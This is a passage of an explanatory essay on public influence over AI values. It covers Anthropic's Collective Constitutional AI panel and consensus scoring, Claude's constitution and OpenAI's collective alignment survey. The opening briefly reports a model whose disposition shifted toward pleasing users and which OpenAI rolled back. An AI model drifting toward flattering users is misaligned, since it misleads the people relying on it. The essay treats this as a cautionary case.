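The shift was a change in the model's general disposition, because it affected how the model treated people on almost any subject. This is the hardest kind of change to achieve by publishing text. It required a preference shared by a great many users and a company that had chosen to reward it. It was also very easy to undo. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

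### A constitution from a thousand Americans

A thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked people for rules instead. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had some familiarity with generative AI, because participants in an earlier trial without this condition had submitted confused or irrelevant suggestions.

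The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

A simple majority could have ignored a minority's objections, so the organisers used a stricter rule. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement got the score

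consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.74. If everyone in group A agrees but only 70% of group B does, the score is 0.70, although overall support is almost the same when the groups are equal in size. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the first statement would be included. The organisers chose this cutoff to give the public constitution the same number of distinct ideas, 95, as the one Anthropic's staff had written.

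The rules then entered training through Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. A grader model compares two possible replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as giving balanced information. These choices become preference data. One sentence from the public can therefore affect far more comparisons than its supporters could make by hand.

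Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, so comparing them is a good test of what the public's input changed. The models were equally capable, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls this difference "clear but small". On contentious subjects, the public model was also more likely to reframe a question positively than to refuse it.

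The models' political leanings were similar, and both gave survey answers closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The selection rule may be part of the reason. The rejected statements included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A process that keeps only widely shared rules produces few rules on divisive questions, which are often the ones campaigners care about most.

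The small effect may also understate what public rules can do. Anthropic used the same prompts to train both models and thinks this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's rules may have had few relevant prompts. But the two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, so a large difference was unlikely.

The organisers, rather than the public, chose the country, the screening questions, the 21 statements that started the discussion, the cutoff and the final wording. The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove. To their credit, the organisers published these decisions and the anonymised data, so outsiders can dispute specific choices.

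### What reached the models people use

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, from March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the public process to the constitution of Claude, its commercial model. Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were unchanged.

One principle is a modest result for the work of 1,002 people, but it applied to a product used by far more people than any of them could have reached by publishing an essay. Anthropic says the principle reduced stereotype bias in the model.

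The company has since replaced that list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts but does not mention a public panel or vote. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Each reviewer may have had more influence than a member of the 2023 panel, since reviewers could comment on the whole document's reasoning, but they represented a much narrower group of people.

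Claude uses the new constitution to generate conversations, replies and rankings of replies, which Anthropic can use to train later models. Anthropic says that post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed to match the values in the constitution. An outside reviewer who persuaded the company to change one paragraph might therefore affect thousands of training examples. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Anthropic chose whose ethics the document contains.

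OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about the company's own rules, the Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI has also analysed the criteria that participants rated or wrote themselves, which give a fuller picture of their values than a choice between two answers. The company still decides which disagreements lead to a change and how to train on the new wording.

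Public input has therefore influenced the written rules of at least two leading developers. The evidence that it changed a model's behaviour is weaker, and the best of it is still a 2023 comparison of two small models.

### More effect, less independence

Contributions at this stage seem to have more effect than text on the open web. A few thousand comparisons can shift a small model's priorities, and a single written principle can guide any number of them. The experiments aren't a fair comparison of the two routes, though, because Liu and colleagues put their pairs straight into training, while an essay has to get past crawlers and filters and then compete with billions of other documents. A preference dataset also has no effect unless a developer uses it.

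The largest difference is who can take part. Anyone can publish an essay, but an American adult had roughly one chance in 260,000 of a place on Anthropic's panel. Even ordinary chatbot use can influence a model only if the company allows it. Claude 3 was not trained on conversations from Anthropic's users, so they could not have influenced it through what they typed or rated in the chatbot. For Claude 4, the company included data from users who had opted in and work by paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

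Contractors have more regular access to post-training than the public does, but they have little independence. If an annotator prefers the anti-peat answer when the company's instructions call for a neutral one, the company considers that a mistake, and the annotator may lose the job.

The developer can also take back the influence it grants. Before the next training run, it can lower the weight on ratings or rewrite a principle without finding every related page in a web crawl. The influence of published essays is harder to take back, because copies can stay in archives for years and enter the training data of several companies. A campaign that has won a change in one company's rules would therefore be wise to keep publishing essays too.

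Without a gatekeeper, a rating system that counted every vote equally would be easier for volunteers to influence, but also for fraudsters, governments and companies with thousands of fake accounts. The 2023 panel was harder to fill with fake participants because a survey company recruited its members. Developers could keep that protection and still give up some control, for example by letting an independent body choose the panel and by publishing a reason for each recommendation they reject.
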